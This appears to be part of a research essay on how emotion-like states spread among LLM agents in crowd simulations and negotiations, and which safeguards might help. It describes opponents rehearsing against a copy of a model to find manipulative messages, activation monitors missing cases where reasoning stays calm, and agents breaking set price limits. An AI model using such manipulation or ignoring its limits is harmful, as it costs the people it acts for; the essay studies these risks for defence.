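A story could affect agents that never read it if the agents that did can pass on its effect. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) tested this in a simulated crowd, with no rule that copied emotion from one agent to another. About every three seconds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read a description of what each agent could see and hear, along with the agent's personality, recent memories and current scores for valence and arousal. It then updated the two scores and chose a facial expression, gesture, sound and way of moving, which nearby agents could perceive.

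In one test, 26 agents stood in an 80-metre lane, with four panicked agents at one end. Alarm travelled down the lane at roughly 1 metre per second and faded with distance. Within 12 metres of the panicked group, 97% of agents became alarmed at some point, compared with 15% of those at the far end. When agents could not perceive each other's expressions, the average share of alarmed readings fell from 60% to 9%.

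Some of this spread looks like reasoning about danger. Agents who could see only gestures became alarmed about twice as often as those who could see only faces. In their written reasoning, agents took a shielding gesture as a sign of a nearby threat, but a frightened face as a sign of how that person felt. Similarly, a trading agent that reads a rival's worried message about losses may respond more to the losses than to the worry.

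A calm minority helped only a little. In a building evacuation with 24 agents, Durupinar replaced two or four ordinary agents with calm, organised ones, who called out reassurance almost every time they acted:

| Calm agents | Others in a panicked state | Others showing alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 46% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 69% | 31% |

Even this result may overstate the value of reassurance, because each calm agent replaced an ordinary agent that could have spread the panic. Replacing the same number of ordinary agents with silent ones would show how much the reassurance itself adds.

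Anger spread more in a crowd of disagreeable agents than in an average one. When Durupinar added four angry provocateurs to a crowd squeezing through a gate, signs of anger among the others rose from 31% to 54% if their prompts described them as disagreeable. In an average crowd, signs of anger rose only from 8% to 14%, and most of the reaction was fear. A company that instructs its agents to be tough may therefore make them more likely to pick up a rival's anger.

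Durupinar also fitted a standard model of an infection that people can catch repeatedly. If *I* is the share of alarmed agents, *β* the rate at which alarm spreads and *γ* the rate at which agents calm down, then

change in *I* = *βI*(1 − *I*) − *γI*

When *β* is greater than *γ*, setting the change to zero gives a lasting alarm level of 1 − *γ*/*β*. Otherwise the alarm dies out. The median ratio of *β* to *γ* was 1.4, so the formula predicts that about 29% of agents stay alarmed. The observed average after the crowd had reached safety was 22%, though single runs ended anywhere from 0 to 76%. At a ratio of 1.4, cutting transmission by 30% would eventually end the alarm without calming any agent directly. The formula is only a rough guide, since it does not predict an early peak of 47%.

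Results depended heavily on the model. In 20 runs with GPT-4o-mini, alarm never spread from the panicked group to anyone else. The panicked agents showed alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% under Gemini, so the other agents had almost nothing to react to. Those other agents might still have become alarmed if the panicked group had shown more alarm.

The prompts also told every agent to role-play a person and to take its current feelings into account, so some emotional influence was built in, as Durupinar acknowledges. Negotiating agents rarely get such instructions, and they see offers and messages instead of screams. The simulation shows that a network of agents can sustain an affect-like state, but not that a network of buyers and sellers would do so or that such a state would change their prices.

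### Opponents who know what works

An opponent that knows which emotional reactions are profitable can provoke them on purpose. *EvoEmo* did something like this by evolving a separate sequence of emotions for each pairing of buyer and seller models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that changes in prices, ratings and psychological nudges shifted shopping agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. An opponent gains more from a reaction's predictability than from its size, because it can't rely on a reaction that varies from one conversation to the next.

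Agents are easier to study in this way than people. A seller can practise 1,000 times on a copy of the model that a customer's agent runs on, which it can't do with the customer. Once the seller finds a message that works, it can use that message against every agent built on the model. It can find and exploit habits that have nothing to do with emotion in the same way, such as always cooperating in the last round.

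The evidence so far suggests such losses would usually be modest. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. That gap includes every advantage of a stronger model, and emotional tactics are probably a small part of it. An opponent that had practised against one model might do better, but it would have to practise again when the model changed.

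### How well would the safeguards work?

A company could monitor its agents' emotion vectors and pause a negotiation when one rises sharply. The best argument for this is that Claude's desperation vector affected its behaviour even when its written reasoning stayed calm. But a seller's sadness vector may rise because the buyer's message is sad, without affecting the seller's decision. In Kumar and colleagues' trust games, negative emotion at near-natural levels barely changed a model's choices, so harmless rises would probably trigger many of the alarms.

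False alarms can outnumber correct ones when distorted decisions are rare. Suppose emotion distorts 1 decision in 100, and the monitor flags 90% of distorted decisions and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, it flags 90 distorted ones and 495 sound ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. Monitoring also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that rent a commercial model don't have.

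Removing emotional text before a decision takes fewer resources. One agent could talk to the user and pass only the task, budget and preferences to a second agent that does the buying. The crowd simulation supports this, since alarm nearly disappeared when agents could not perceive each other's expressions. But the same filter would have blocked a warning about a real fire. In a negotiation, it could remove a supplier's angry complaint about late payment along with the information that the supplier is about to leave.

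Adding calming text seems less reliable than deleting the upsetting text. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), mindfulness exercises lowered the anxiety GPT-4 reported after traumatic stories, but not to its original level. Since models' reports follow their activations only loosely, a lower anxiety score might not mean better decisions. The shopping experiment could test both methods by giving some agents a calming exercise after the story and deleting the story for others.

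The evidence for auditing an agent's written reasoning is weaker, because auditing reduced drift only slightly in Lin and colleagues' games and would miss cases like Claude's.

Fixed limits don't depend on detecting an emotion, but they have to be enforced outside the model. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents price limits as a critical rule and told them to check every offer against those limits. When no sensible deal existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

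Ordinary software can block such deals if agents submit binding offers through a separate command, as they did in the Yale study. The software then doesn't have to guess whether a price in a message is an offer. It could also require a person's approval before an agent cancels a contract or imposes a large penalty. But a limit only prevents the worst outcomes. If a sad message persuades a buyer with a $100 limit to pay $95 instead of $75, the software will still allow the deal.

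Limits on penalties can also be too strict. In the price-war calculation, two rounds of retaliation were enough to deter a reasonably patient seller. If a rule allowed only one round, cheating would always be profitable, because the penalty would only equal the gain and come later. A cap that prevents endless feuds should still allow a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

There is a good case for testing each new model in a standard set of cooperation games, because results from one model often fail to hold for the next. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite spread alarm in completely different ways, and Gemini's response to faces fell sharply in a single generation. But a single cooperation score would be misleading. A model that always cooperates would get a perfect score, even though opponents could exploit it and it would also cooperate with a cartel. The games should be disguised,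 and they should include partners that deserve retaliation and rivals that propose fixing prices, each with and without emotional text.

### Should agents hide emotion or ignore it?

Training agents to always sound calm might stop emotion from spreading through messages, but it could also hide an agent's state without removing it. When Durupinar gave individual agents a panicked state in a harmless setting, those with a stable personality kept a neutral face in all 40 trials, while anxious agents frowned and shielded themselves in all 40. The state was just two numbers in a prompt, so this illustrates hiding but doesn't prove that trained models do it. In the evacuation, four calm agents similarly reduced visible alarm in those around them by a third but the panicked state by only a tenth.

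Expressing anger can also replace acting on it, as it seems to for people who can send the other player a note. If agents work the same way, banning complaints could lead to more broken deals. Researchers could test this by letting language model responders in the ultimatum game send a free note with their decision. In the meantime, a company could let an agent report frustration to its operator but not to other agents.

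Agents that ignore emotion altogether would lose useful information about what others intend to do. Suppose an agent has a deal worth 100 dollars, would get 20 dollars from its best alternative, and is considering a demand for 10 more. If *p* is the probability that the demand ends the talks, making it is worthwhile when

110 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* > 100

which means *p* must be below 1/9, or about 11%. If the risk is normally 5%, the demand is worth making, with an expected value of 105.50 dollars. If an angry message means the risk is 20%, the expected value falls to 92 dollars, and an agent that ignored the anger would lose money on average.

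An opponent who understands this calculation has a reason to fake anger. If so many opponents fake it that an angry message raises the risk to only 10%, the agent should make the demand anyway. The agent should therefore weigh a display by how often it has predicted behaviour in the past. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested may have been doing something like this when they relied mainly on a partner's record.

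### From scripted games to real markets

A game with a scripted partner is good evidence that an emotion can change a model's choice, because everything else stays the same, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen when the partner can respond. In the Yale study, o3 as a seller captured 88% of the available gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% against another copy of itself. If changing the opponent can shift the result by 20 percentage points, a test with one fixed script covers only a small part of what an agent will meet.

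Simulation results also differ from those of Project Deal, the nearest thing to a field test. Luca and colleagues' simulated buyers almost never closed a deal when told to be angry, while aggressive instructions made no significant difference in Project Deal. Aggression isn't the same as anger, and Project Deal was too small to rule out moderate effects. Its agents also had many possible partners and a detailed brief from a real person, so a single line about style may have less effect in that setting.

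*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in the same bargaining games. People and models earned about the same in total but used different trading strategies. A model could therefore match people's average earnings in a calm market and still respond differently from how people would when another agent expresses anger.

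Unnaturally strong steering and prompts that name the emotion probably make emotion look more important than it would be in a real market. Short games could make it look less important, because a feud has little time to develop in 20 rounds.

Anthropic's parallel markets could help close part of this gap. Researchers could run several copies of a market with the same people, goods and instructions, and in some copies give a random half of the agents an upsetting but irrelevant paragraph. They could then compare the same item's price across copies and check whether agents that never saw the paragraph also changed their prices after dealing with agents that had. Project Deal estimated price differences of two or three dollars from 161 items that sold more than once, so an effect of that size should be detectable in a market only slightly larger.
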